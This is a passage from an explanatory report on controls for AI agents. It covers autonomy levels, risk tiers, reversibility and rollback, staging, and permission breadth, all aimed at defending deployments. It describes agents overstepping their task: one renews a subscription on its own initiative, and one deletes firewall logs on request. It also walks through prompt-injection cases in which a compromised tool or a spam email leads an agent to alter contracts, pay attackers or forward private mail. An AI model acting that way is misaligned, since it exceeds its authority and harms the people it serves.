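Feng and colleagues do not attach a set of security controls to each level. They suggest that the levels could guide testing, with more scrutiny of long-term planning at Levels 4 and 5, and of when and how the agent asks for feedback at Levels 2 and 3. They also give a reason not to rely on the level alone, arguing that an agent that needs only one click of approval to do something dangerous poses a similar risk to one that needs none.

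### Certifying a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates so that outsiders can rely on an agent's stated level. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. An independent body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Feng and colleagues name the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as possible issuers.

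A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. For example, if a retailer gave its certified refund agent a tool for deleting customer accounts, the earlier tests would not have covered when the agent asks before deleting an account. Feng and colleagues suggest a quicker review for minor updates, which matters because developers may change an agent's prompts and tools often.

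In the proposed test, the tester first runs the agent without help and rates it Level 5 if it succeeds on enough tasks. If the agent fails, the tester adds approvals, then feedback, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This test measures how much help an agent needs to do well, which may differ from how much supervision it gets. Suppose a retailer runs a refund agent all night with nobody watching, and it gets half the refunds wrong. The agent would fail the first round of the test and might pass only with a person working beside it, so the tester would rate it Level 2 even though it runs at Level 5 in use. The test makes the level depend on capability, which the definition was meant to exclude, and it could give the lowest ratings to the agents that most need watching. A certifier would do better to check which actions the agent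 can complete when nobody responds.

### Letting the worst score decide

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines Feng and colleagues' levels with twelve other scores. The Responsible AI Institute, where all three authors work, published it in July 2026. Khoo, Foo and Lee, from Singapore's GovTech agency and a Singapore university, have a separate framework also called ARC.

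An assessor scores each dimension as 1, 2 or 3. The last column below gives Liu and colleagues' scores for a typical decision-support system, such as one that advises doctors or bankers.

| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 1 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
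| Action authority | Full power to execute transactions | 1 |
| System reach | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 1 |
| Blast radius | Harm across the enterprise or to the public | 2 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 1 |
| Control authority | Direction of whole fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 3 |
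| Aggregation risk | Harm from combining data across sessions | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes for data to leave | 1 |

The scores add up to 17, an average of 1.42. An agent belongs in Tier 3, the highest, if it scores 3 on any dimension or operates at Feng and colleagues' Level 5. It belongs in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and in Tier 1 only if every score is 1. The decision-support system belongs in Tier 3 because of its data alone, although it can only give advice.

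Tier 1 includes documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch and limits on the model's behaviour. For Tier 3, Liu and colleagues list continuous monitoring, third-party validation and regulatory reporting, and say some agents may need board approval before launch. A separate checklist, covering matters such as personal data and financial transactions, affects which controls the framework recommends but doesn't change an agent's tier.

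Under this rule, an agent's tier is its highest score, and the average never changes the result. If every score is 1, the average is also 1. A single 2 puts the agent in Tier 2 however low the average is, and a single 3 puts it in Tier 3.

The autonomy level makes little difference either. A Level 5 agent has no real-time oversight, so it already scores 3 for autonomy. Agents at Levels 3 and 4 can act without approval for every step, so they score at least 2 and already reach Tier 2. In practice, one high score is enough to raise an agent's tier, even though the scheme considers many factors.

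Liu and colleagues defend that rule on the grounds that low-risk properties should never offset a high-risk one. This is reasonable for an agent with access to medical records, which does not become safer because it has no memory. But the rule does little to rank agents. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 531,441 combinations, of which one leads to Tier 1, 4,095 lead to Tier 2 and the other 527,345 (about 99 per cent) lead to Tier 3. Real agents won't be spread evenly over the combinations, but of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score as examples, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. One of those in Tier 2 is a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types, although they write elsewhere in the paper to expect Tier 1 for such tools. A company with a fixed budget for safety would still have to decide which of its many Tier 3 agents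 to secure first.

The paper provides no independent validation of the scores. Liu and colleagues call them illustrative, say they do not describe specific assessed systems, and accept that different users may score the same agent differently. One of their examples could easily be scored differently. They give an agent that makes purchases and payments a 1 for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory systems, and place it in Tier 2. Their rubric gives a 3 for full power to execute transactions, which would put the agent in Tier 3. The Responsible AI Institute has made the classification part of a programme for financial firms, which NatWest's head of responsible AI chairs. This shows industry interest, but it is not evidence that higher-tier agents cause more harm or that the controls reduce it.

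The institute treats a tier as provisional. Saxena, in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, describes payment agents that began by flagging anomalies for staff. Over about eighteen months, banks relaxed the confirmation steps, raised the autonomy thresholds and connected new systems without anyone reviewing the original approval. She wants agents reclassified whenever their authority, tools or access to data materially change. A company applying this should count the removal of an approval step as a change in authority, because the banks in her example relaxed those steps first.

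### Who signs off on each level?

The Cloud Security Alliance has not settled on a set of autonomy levels. In January 2026, its co-founder and chief executive, Jim Reavis, sketched six levels modelled on the car industry's levels for automated driving, but wrote that he was unsure whether the idea was worth developing (Reavis, 2026, *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*). The Alliance also has a "v2" control framework, but it is labelled as unofficial AI-assisted research.

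| Level | What the agent may do | Main controls | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give information only | Checks on output quality and leaks | Not specified |
| 1 | Act once a person approves each action | Approval gate | Business owner |
| 2 | Carry out a plan or batch that a person has approved | Limits to the approved plan, a way to pause, and rollback | Manager and security team |
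| 3 | Decide alone within set boundaries | Enforced boundaries, escalation and logs | Formal review board |
| 4 | Act across a broad scope while people watch for anomalies | Continuous monitoring and a fast kill switch | Executives, who accept the risk in writing |
| 5 | Set its own goals | None adequate today, in Reavis's view | Nobody: he advises against deployment |

Level 2 fills a gap that AWS leaves between approving every action and approving none. An employee could review a list of fifty refunds once and let the agent pay them all. This saves time, but one careless approval releases fifty payments, so the agent must not be able to add to the list after the employee approves it.

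Reavis also assigns duties to managers. Higher levels require approval from more senior people and more frequent reviews, from once a year at Level 1 to perhaps once a week at Level 4. A department that wanted to remove an approval gate would then have to persuade someone with the authority to refuse. This could have interrupted the drift that Saxena describes, if the department had reported the change.

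Reavis asks whether an agent should drop automatically from Level 3 to Level 1 when something looks wrong. AWS already recommends that kind of response, and Huang suggests reducing his security agent's autonomy if its confidence falls below 85 per cent. Confidence is a poor trigger if the model estimates it itself, because an agent following a malicious instruction may still report high confidence. Failed tool calls or unusual payments are better signals because other software can observe them. The company also needs people ready to take over. Without them, an agent that suddenly needs approval for hundreds of refunds a day will stop working, or its reviewers will approve refunds too quickly.

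Reavis accepts that autonomy alone does not determine risk, so he suggests a second table that matches controls to each combination of autonomy and capability. For financial transactions, the controls would be approval of every payment at Level 1, limits on each batch at Level 2, and limits on amounts and vendors at Level 3. He leaves open whether any agent should have Level 4 autonomy over payments, physical systems or actions that could cause irreversible harm.

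## How should reversibility affect the controls?

When people can undo an agent's mistakes quickly and easily, an organisation can let the agent act and check its work afterwards. Otherwise, someone has to check before the agent acts, which is why so many schemes require approval specifically for irreversible actions. It is hard to know which actions are reversible, because an action's consequences can remain after someone reverses it.

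### An action and its consequences

A company may lose only a few minutes restoring a deleted file from a backup. If it sends a wrong email, it can only send a correction, and the reader may already have acted on the email. If the email contained customers' personal data, a correction doesn't help, because nobody can recall data from a person who has read or copied it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition. The paper also sorts actions into five classes, and the third column below shows how they apply to the refund agent.

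| Class | What recovery takes | Refund agent | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: No effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Looks up an order | Act alone |
| R1: Restorable | Putting back the recorded state | Edits an internal note that has a saved earlier version | Act, then notify someone |
| R2: Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Issues store credit that the retailer can cancel | Ask, or act within an approved budget |
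| R3: Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Pays money into a customer's bank account | Ask every time |
| R4: Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Emails one customer's details to another | Never act alone |

The policy for R4 is too strict if a company applies it without considering severity. Any message deliberately sent to an outsider counts as R4, so the refund agent would need approval to tell a customer that her money is on its way. Waghmare and Sufi themselves say that reversibility doesn't replace an assessment of severity.

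### How reading can cause irreversible harm

IMDA's reversibility factor applies only to agents that can modify data or systems. A company that looked only at reversibility could therefore wrongly conclude that a read-only agent needs few controls. Such an agent can still expose data, as Huang's fraud detection agent could, and IMDA treats access to sensitive data as a separate factor.

The risk grows when the agent can also send messages. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they could publish the key. The company could replace the key, but it couldn't undo anything an intruder had already done with it.

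Even fetching a web page can send data out, because an attacker may get the agent to include a secret in the page's address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore built a guard that, once an agent has read data, asks for approval before any action that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The guard was tested on 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The harmful action could be identified in 29 successful attacks. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 of these actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. The difference of 11 arose because the guard treats web visits as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have made only nine more approval requests than the simpler rule, but both would have interrupted each run about 1.6 times on average. The recordings can't show whether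 a reviewer would have refused the harmful requests.

### Snapshots and rollback

Few researchers have built ways to undo what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing effects on outside systems were even rarer.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback restores that copy. *Planarian* (2026) describes a design that takes snapshots of an agent's local and remote environments together between tool calls, so that a rollback doesn't leave them out of sync. The agent keeps its memory of failed attempts after a rollback, which could help it avoid repeating them.

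Rollback can destroy other people's work. When Waghmare and Sufi rolled back files that someone else had edited after the agent, restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. A method that compared the saved, agent-edited and current versions kept the later edit if the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the file for a person to resolve if they were on the same line. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row added afterwards. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check for that state would have missed the loss.

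Whether undo works can also depend on the software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and restored it, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box but Safari did not, and none recovered a draft from a rich-text editor. These were small tests on prepared examples, so they show that undo can fail but not how often.

Someone also has to choose the right snapshot to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a snapshot can be technically consistent and still contain an outdated plan or a document that failed validation. If an attacker plants a false instruction in an agent's memory on Monday and staff notice on Thursday, restoring Wednesday's snapshot brings the instruction back.

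*Revisable by Design* (2026) observes that software can always roll back what an agent knows by cutting its context short, but can only partly roll back the agent's effects on its environment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues showed in *ACRFence* (2026) that this mismatch can cause harm. In their example, an agent pays Bob $500 and then contacts a service that Bob controls. The service sends a faulty reply that crashes the agent, and the software restores it to a point before the payment. The agent doesn't remember paying, so it pays again. It also generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the payment as new.

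In tests with a simulated bank, all ten trials that restored the agent to an earlier state produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. A dishonest employee could also restore an agent to the moment after a manager approved one deletion, then reuse the approval to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals. Records of payments and approvals therefore need to be stored where restoring the agent can't erase them.

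### Delays and staging

Delaying an action keeps it reversible for longer. The retailer's one-day hold on refunds does this, but it helps only if a person or a program looks for errors during that day. Delays also don't suit urgent work, such as disconnecting an infected computer from a network.

Staging holds actions until they pass a check. In Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, the agent edits a private copy of the files while its outgoing messages and other external actions wait in a queue. Software examines the whole task and releases or discards the changes. Cordon also records which results came from which data, so it can detect, for example, when a chat message is based on a log containing a secret key.

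Chen and colleagues tested their defence, Cordon, on 45 workflows that they designed to include risky combinations of steps. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Because the team built both the workflows and the defence, this result is weak evidence that Cordon would stop attacks they did not anticipate.

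A separate experiment in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compared staging with repair after the event. It tested each method on 500 emails that should never have been sent, because the workflows that produced them failed or were cancelled.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo earlier steps after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
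| Hold emails until the workflow succeeds | 0 |
| Hold irreversible actions, but misclassify the emails | 300 |

Every method still delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods that held emails back also sent no unwanted ones, so the benefit comes from holding the message and not from Atomix in particular. The misclassified emails show that this protection depends on correct labels, because the software never holds an irreversible action that a developer has marked as reversible.

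Staging can't protect against actions that bypass it, and it can't make several outside actions succeed or fail together. If an agent has staged two payments and the second fails after the first goes through, the staging software can't reverse the first. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that only the payment services could solve this, by agreeing to confirm both payments or neither.

### Compensating transactions

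A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund after a mistaken charge. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car. If a later step fails, software cancels the completed bookings in reverse order. The hotel may still keep a cancellation fee, and it may have turned away another guest while the room was booked.

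Companies can offer compensation only if outside services support it. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that accepts ordinary language, proposes that services provide an "undo" operation for each action and report its conditions and deadline. If one service relies on others, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole action. Some services might let a customer cancel an action without a refund, and others might offer no undo.

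Compensation also requires knowing whether the original action happened. A payment service may take the money and lose its connection before confirming. If the agent assumes failure and tries again, the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault with two small open-weight models and three recovery methods. The agents completed 83.5 per cent of tasks under normal conditions. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered correctly in only 46.7 per cent of the trials in which they could normally complete the task. Simply retrying caused duplicate actions in 53.3 per cent of trials.

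An idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it, can prevent this. The three services in the test that supported these keys produced no duplicates. Six others had no protection against repeats, so the overall duplicate rate with keys was still 45.4 per cent. A company therefore has to check that each service supports the keys. The duplicate payments to Bob show why the model shouldn't generate the key. Ordinary code could create it from the refund case number, so a restored agent would reuse the same one.

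Another approach is to check, before the agent acts, whether its action could be reversed or compensated for. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), people listed the actions that could do this for each tool call. The software looks for a sequence of these actions and scores it from 0 to 1 according to its weakest step. It blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.8.

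This improved average task scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of work. It helped four of six models with airline tasks, but five of the six did worse on retail tasks. One stronger model's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the software may also have blocked some damaging actions. But customers often want actions that are hard to reverse, so blocking them all would also block useful work. Asking for approval would let some of that work continue.

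### Testing Dayos's "fully reversible" tier

Dayos used reversibility to decide how much its IT support agent could do alone. According to IMDA's case study, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the tickets into three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | Agent's role |
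|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution and acts once the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Changes to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases of new software | None |

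According to IMDA's case study, staff can correct Tier 1 errors "without any lasting damage". This is true of status enquiries if the person asking is entitled to the answer, but not always of password resets and access requests.

Suppose an intruder poses as an employee and requests a password reset. The agent asks the user to confirm, but this doesn't help because the user is the intruder. The agent then gives the intruder access to the employee's account. Dayos can change the password later, but if the intruder has already read the employee's email, Dayos can't undo that. Dayos's audit samples tickets every two weeks, so it might find this one too late or miss it.

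Dayos's categories also seem to overlap. Granting an access request usually changes someone's permissions, but Dayos puts access requests in Tier 1 and permission changes in Tier 3. Under Waghmare and Sufi's classes, changes to access or credentials are R3, so the agent would have to ask every time.

Dayos could keep much of the time saving by dividing these tickets further. The agent could reset a password after a separate system confirms the person's identity, for example by calling a phone number already on file. It could grant access to a shared calendar without approval but ask the data's owner before granting access to payroll records. Access that expires after a day would limit how much an intruder could read, though it wouldn't take back anything they had already read.

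The case study doesn't explain how Dayos combined its three scores, and the answer to the question about human review could be a reason for or against automation. If reviewing every password reset is impractical, that might seem to justify automating them. But when an action is severe and irreversible, the impracticality of human review is a reason not to give the job to an agent at all.

### When is approval worth its cost?

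The rule below is an invented illustration and does not come from any published scheme. It estimates the expected loss from one action:

Expected loss = p × [(1 − r) × H + r × c]

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, r is the chance that someone undoes a wrong action in time, H is the harm if nobody does, and c is the cost of undoing it. If reviewers catch a share q of wrong actions, approval saves q times the expected loss. Approval is worthwhile when it saves more than the review costs.

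Suppose 1 per cent of actions are wrong, reviewers catch half of them, an uncorrected mistake costs $10,000 and undoing one costs $50.

| Chance of undoing a mistake in time | Expected loss per action | Saving from approval | Does a $2 review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10.45 | About $5.20 | Yes |
| 99.9% | $0.60 | $0.30 | No |

The break-even point is about a 96.5 per cent chance of repairing a mistake, so a backup that usually works may not be good enough to replace approval. That chance also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. If staff notice only 90 per cent of mistakes in time and a backup can repair 99.9 per cent of those, the overall chance is about 90 per cent, and approval is worthwhile again. Better monitoring could therefore do more than a better backup to make approval unnecessary.

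Under this rule, an action doesn't need approval just because it is irreversible. If nobody can undo an action, the expected loss is p × H. With a 1 per cent error rate, that is $100 for an action that could cause $10,000 of harm, but one cent for a message that could cause $1 of harm. The refund agent could therefore send routine updates without approval, provided they couldn't contain another customer's data.

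An attack can greatly increase p, the probability that an action is wrong. If half the actions were wrong, requiring approval would save about $15 per action, even with a 99.9 per cent chance of undoing each mistake. This supports the automatic drop in autonomy that Reavis considers.

### How small actions add up

The rule applies to each action separately, but an agent can make mistakes faster than people can undo them. Suppose a retailer can cancel any $100 refund within 24 hours of issuing it. Its agent issues false refunds for four hours before staff stop it. Working around the clock, staff can then cancel 50 an hour.

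If the agent issues 250 refunds an hour, it has issued 1,000 by the time staff stop it. Staff then have at least 20 hours before any hold expires, which is enough to cancel every refund. If it issues 2,000 an hour, there are 8,000 to cancel, and staff can cancel at most 1,200 before the last hold expires. The retailer would have to recover the other 6,800 refunds, worth $680,000, from customers, although each refund was reversible when the agent made it. The rate limit should therefore depend on how quickly staff can notice and undo mistakes, as well as on how many requests the software can handle.

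Later decisions can also make an early mistake harder to undo. In IMDA's example, an agent invents a stock figure, which leads other steps to order too much or too little. Someone can correct the figure in seconds, but the company may already have contracts with suppliers. A limit on the total value of new orders would stop the ordering before it grew too large, even if each order looked reasonable.

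Some actions remove the means of recovery. Deleting one of 30 backups usually does little harm, but deleting all 30 could make every earlier mistake permanent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and also obeys a request to "clean up the firewall logs". Without those logs, investigators may not know what else they need to undo. An agent that can change a system shouldn't be able to delete that system's backups or logs.

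Cordon can catch some of these cases by counting actions before releasing them. In one test, a cleanup command would have deleted an unusually large number of files, all in a folder the agent had permission to change. Cordon cancelled the whole batch because the number exceeded a limit. Checking each file separately could have allowed every deletion.

A rate limit doesn't stop an attacker who works slowly, but the daily cap on total refunds limits the loss. If the cap is $10,000, a fraud that staff discover after three days can cost at most $30,000. The cap has to cover all the retailer's agents together, because ten agents with separate caps could lose ten times as much. It should also count pending refunds, or an agent could queue thousands before the first payment registered. Legitimate refunds might exceed the cap during a busy sales period, in which case a person could approve a temporary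 increase.

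## How should the breadth of permissions affect the controls?

The broader an agent's permissions, the more damage it can do when it makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. An organisation can narrow the permissions, add checks before the most harmful actions, or both. It first has to work out how broad the permissions are, and counting the agent's tools is a poor way to do that.

### Describing breadth

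IMDA describes an agent's action space in terms of the systems it can reach (a sandbox, the organisation's own databases or outside services) and whether it can change them or only read from them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to limit access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes a task needs. The table applies these ideas to the refund agent and adds limits on money and on passing access to others.

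| Question | Narrow answer | Broad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems can it reach? | The order database | Orders, payroll and outside websites |
| Can it change what it reads? | No | It can edit and delete records |
| How sensitive is the data? | Product prices | Customers' addresses and payment details |
| Whose records can it see? | Those of the customer in the current case | Every customer's |
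| How much can it pay out? | $100 a refund and $10,000 a day | Any sum |
| How long does its access last? | Until the case closes | Until someone remembers to remove it |
| Can it pass access on? | No | It can grant permissions and create other agents |

A broad answer to the last question can make the others meaningless, because an agent that can read only one folder but can also edit its own permissions effectively has every permission it could give itself. The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges. When one agent delegates to another, they want organisations to require an expiry time and a record for each grant. IMDA generally wants agents not to pass on their authority. Under that rule, a refund agent that created a helper to track parcels could not give it the payment credential.

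### Why counting tools misleads

Suppose one version of the refund agent has ten narrow functions, such as looking up an order, checking a delivery and paying a refund of up to $100. Another version has a single tool that operates a computer through its screen and keyboard. The second version has fewer tools but broader access, because it could get into the retailer's bank account, change a password or write to a supplier. The retailer can review each of the ten functions, but it can't list everything a person could do at a computer.

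An agent's software tools can also give it broader permissions than it needs. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the software security non-profit OWASP's list of risks in language model applications, describes an agent that only needs to save a file. If its developer gives it a tool that can run any operating system command, it can do far more than that. A tool that only writes files would do the job with much less risk.

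A tool's name can also hide its breadth. A connection to a ticketing service might let an agent search tickets, change them, send messages to outsiders and administer the whole service. An update can add a write function to a connection that was read-only when the company approved it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to block new functions until someone responsible has reviewed them.

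The number of tools still matters because each one gives attackers another piece of software to compromise, and its output goes into the model's context. The Five Eyes agencies also warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, which helps anyone who publishes a malicious tool. Counting tools therefore helps estimate how many ways there are into an agent, but reveals little about the damage an attacker could do once inside.

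OpenAI proposes a better measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. A refund agent with a $100 limit could pay a hundred false refunds before a $10,000 daily cap stopped it, so its maximum completed effect is a loss of $10,000, not $100. The version that operates a computer could lose the whole bank balance.

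OpenAI recommends stronger controls as potential impact increases. It advises companies to pay particular attention to changes to live systems, movements of sensitive data, and material financial or external actions. For each, the company should define an enforced limit, the approval required and a way to recover. OpenAI gives no figure for "material" and no set of tiers, so each company must choose its own thresholds. OpenAI sells agents, and its paper reports no measurements of whether the advice reduces harm.

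### How a minor tool can misuse an agent's access

To reduce friction, the company in the Five Eyes agencies' procurement scenario gives an agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust what it does. An attacker who compromises a low-risk tool gains the agent's access and can then alter contracts and approve payments.

The agencies don't specify the tool, but a currency converter would be enough, even though it has no access to money. An attacker who controls the converter can add an instruction to its reply, alongside the exchange rate, for the agent to raise a supplier's contract from $10,000 to $15,000 and pay the new sum. The converter doesn't need permission to pay because the agent already has it. A company that assesses each tool only by what the tool can do would rate the converter as harmless, so it also needs to assess what the agent could do after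 reading the tool's reply.

Software that compares payments with contracts would normally reject a $15,000 payment on a $10,000 contract, but here the agent has access to both and can change the contract first. Giving the two jobs to separate agents with separate credentials would make the comparison useful again. The agencies recommend this separation of duties, along with strict controls on what one agent passes to another. Without those controls, the compromised agent could send the other one an instruction to change the contract.

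This is another case of the confused deputy problem, but here an outside attacker, rather than an employee, uses the agent's greater authority. The finance system confirms that the agent is allowed to approve payments, but nothing checks whether the person behind the request is.

A common remedy is to carry out each request with the permissions of the user who made it. OWASP recommends this, and AWS's identity controls include a version of it. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

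This remedy stops a junior employee from borrowing the agent's access, but it gives much less protection when the user has wide permissions. If a finance director asks an agent to summarise invoices and one contains a malicious instruction, every request the agent then makes carries the director's authority and passes the check. The agent should have only the permissions needed to summarise invoices, which are far fewer than the director's.

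### Combinations and the Rule of Two

The risk from a tool depends on what else the agent can do. A tool for emailing anyone adds little danger to an agent that reads only public price lists. If the agent reads private files and strangers' messages, a stranger could write a message that gets the agent to email them the files. When separate teams approve the file access and the email tool, each may decide correctly without anyone assessing the combination. OpenAI therefore tells companies to test combinations of tools as well as individual ones.

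Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for dangerous combinations. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state, meaning alter data or systems, or communicate externally.

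An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. An attacker sends a spam email that tells the assistant to collect private messages from the user's inbox and forward them. The attack works because the assistant can read the spam, access the inbox and send email. Removing any one of these abilities would stop the theft, though each option has a drawback.

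| Properties kept | Restriction on the assistant | Why the theft fails | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads email only from trusted senders | The spam never reaches the model | An attacker may take over a trusted sender's account |
| A and C | Has no access to sensitive data or systems | There is nothing private to steal | The assistant can't manage a real inbox |
| A and B | Emails only trusted recipients, or sends only after a person checks the draft | The attacker never receives the messages | The assistant can still mislead trusted recipients, or the person may approve carelessly |

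Keeping A and B is the most practical choice for an inbox, but protection differs between letting the assistant email only trusted recipients and having the user check every draft. Meta mentions phishing messages to the user's friends as another possible attack. If the trusted recipients include those friends, the assistant could still send them those messages. Checking every draft could stop this, but it would take the user's time.

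Visiting a web page also counts as external communication, so the travel assistant in Meta's example can search the web but can't visit addresses it has composed itself.

### Can two properties be enough to cause harm?

In *New prompt injection papers*, the developer Willison (2025) welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not just private ones, so an agent without B could change only systems that don't matter for its user's security, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

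Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what counts as sensitive. A public website contains no secrets, but an agent that can change its prices could cost the retailer a lot of money. If the website counts as sensitive for that reason, so does almost any system worth changing. The rule then means that an agent that reads strangers' text should not change anything important without supervision. This is sound advice, but it leaves much less freedom than a choice of any two properties out of three suggests.

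The other pairs can cause harm too. An agent with A and B can read a forged invoice and tell an employee that a supplier has new bank details. The agent doesn't send or change anything, but the employee may pay the attacker. An agent with B and C can cause harm without an attacker. Meta's example is a coding agent that changes live systems with little human involvement and reads only filtered, trusted material. It could still delete a database by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in their answers, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

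Memory creates another gap because the rule applies to a single session. An agent might read a malicious web page on Monday, with no access to private data, and save a note about it. On Tuesday it might open the note while working on customer accounts. Neither session appears to break the rule, but the attacker's text has reached an agent with sensitive access. The company would need to treat the note as untrusted input on Tuesday.

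Meta allows an agent to change properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any malicious text it had read would still be in its context and could lead it to damage data, so the company deploying it should also block changes to those systems.

The rule also doesn't depend on how much harm an action could do. The refund agent reads customers' messages, sees their orders and pays out money, so it has all three properties whether it pays $5 or $5,000. Requiring an employee to approve every $5 refund would cost more than it saved. Meta also allows "another reliable means of validation", and ordinary code may qualify. It could confirm that the customer bought the item, has not already had a refund and will receive the money on the original card. A retailer could reasonably accept that check for small refunds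 and keep human approval for large ones.

### Excessive agency

OWASP attributes the vulnerability it calls excessive agency to three causes, using "agency" for the ability to call tools and act through them. An agent has excessive functionality if its tools can do things the task doesn't require, excessive permissions if the accounts behind those tools have more access than necessary, and excessive autonomy if it can take high-impact actions without an independent check.

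Its example is an assistant that summarises incoming email using a tool that can also send messages. A malicious email contains instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could choose a tool that only reads email, which removes the excess functionality. The developer could instead connect the tool through a read-only account, which removes the excess permissions. Or the assistant could draft messages for the user to send, which removes the excess autonomy.

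Any of these changes would stop the forwarding, but they can fail in different ways. A read-only tool may contain a flaw that lets an attacker send other commands, and restricting the account behind it would help limit the damage. Manual sending works only if the user reads each draft. A summarising assistant never needs to send email, so removing that ability doesn't make it less useful, while requiring approval would only add work. None of the changes prevents a malicious email from distorting the summary.

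OWASP separates these preventive measures from logging and rate limits, which can reduce the damage but don't stop the first harmful action. It has since extended the idea into a principle of least agency, under which an agent should have no more freedom to act than its task requires. Least privilege would limit which orders the refund agent can see. Under least agency, its developers would also consider whether it needs to pay refunds without approval, or whether a fixed program could do the job instead.

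### Giving permissions for one task

OpenAI gives an example in which an ordinary permission check would not be enough. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the company asked it to process invoices, not to enter into contracts.

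A limit on suppliers and amounts can't distinguish this renewal payment from a legitimate one. OpenAI proposes tying the agent's authority to the task and requiring approval for new commitments. A company could enforce this by making the payment tool reject any request without an invoice that matches an approved purchase order. The renewal has no such invoice, so the tool would reject it whatever the agent's intentions.

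OpenAI describes a way to issue permissions for each task. When a user or system starts a task, software creates a token, a digital pass that records who started the task, which agent is running and what the task allows. The software around the agent exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works only for a specific resource and action. For the refund agent, the credential might allow a payment of up to $60 to one customer's card within ten minutes. The payment service itself checks the credential, which expires when the task ends. The software should keep longer-lived credentials out of the model's context, where a prompt injection might make the agent reveal them.

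Narrowing a credential's scope can matter more than shortening its lifetime. If a general refund credential allows 250 refunds an hour of up to $100 each, an attacker who has it could take about $6,200 in 15 minutes or, without a total cap, $600,000 in a day. A credential that works once, for a single $60 refund, limits the loss to $60 however long it lasts. That limit fails if the agent can open refund cases itself, because an attacker could make it open a thousand and collect a credential for each.

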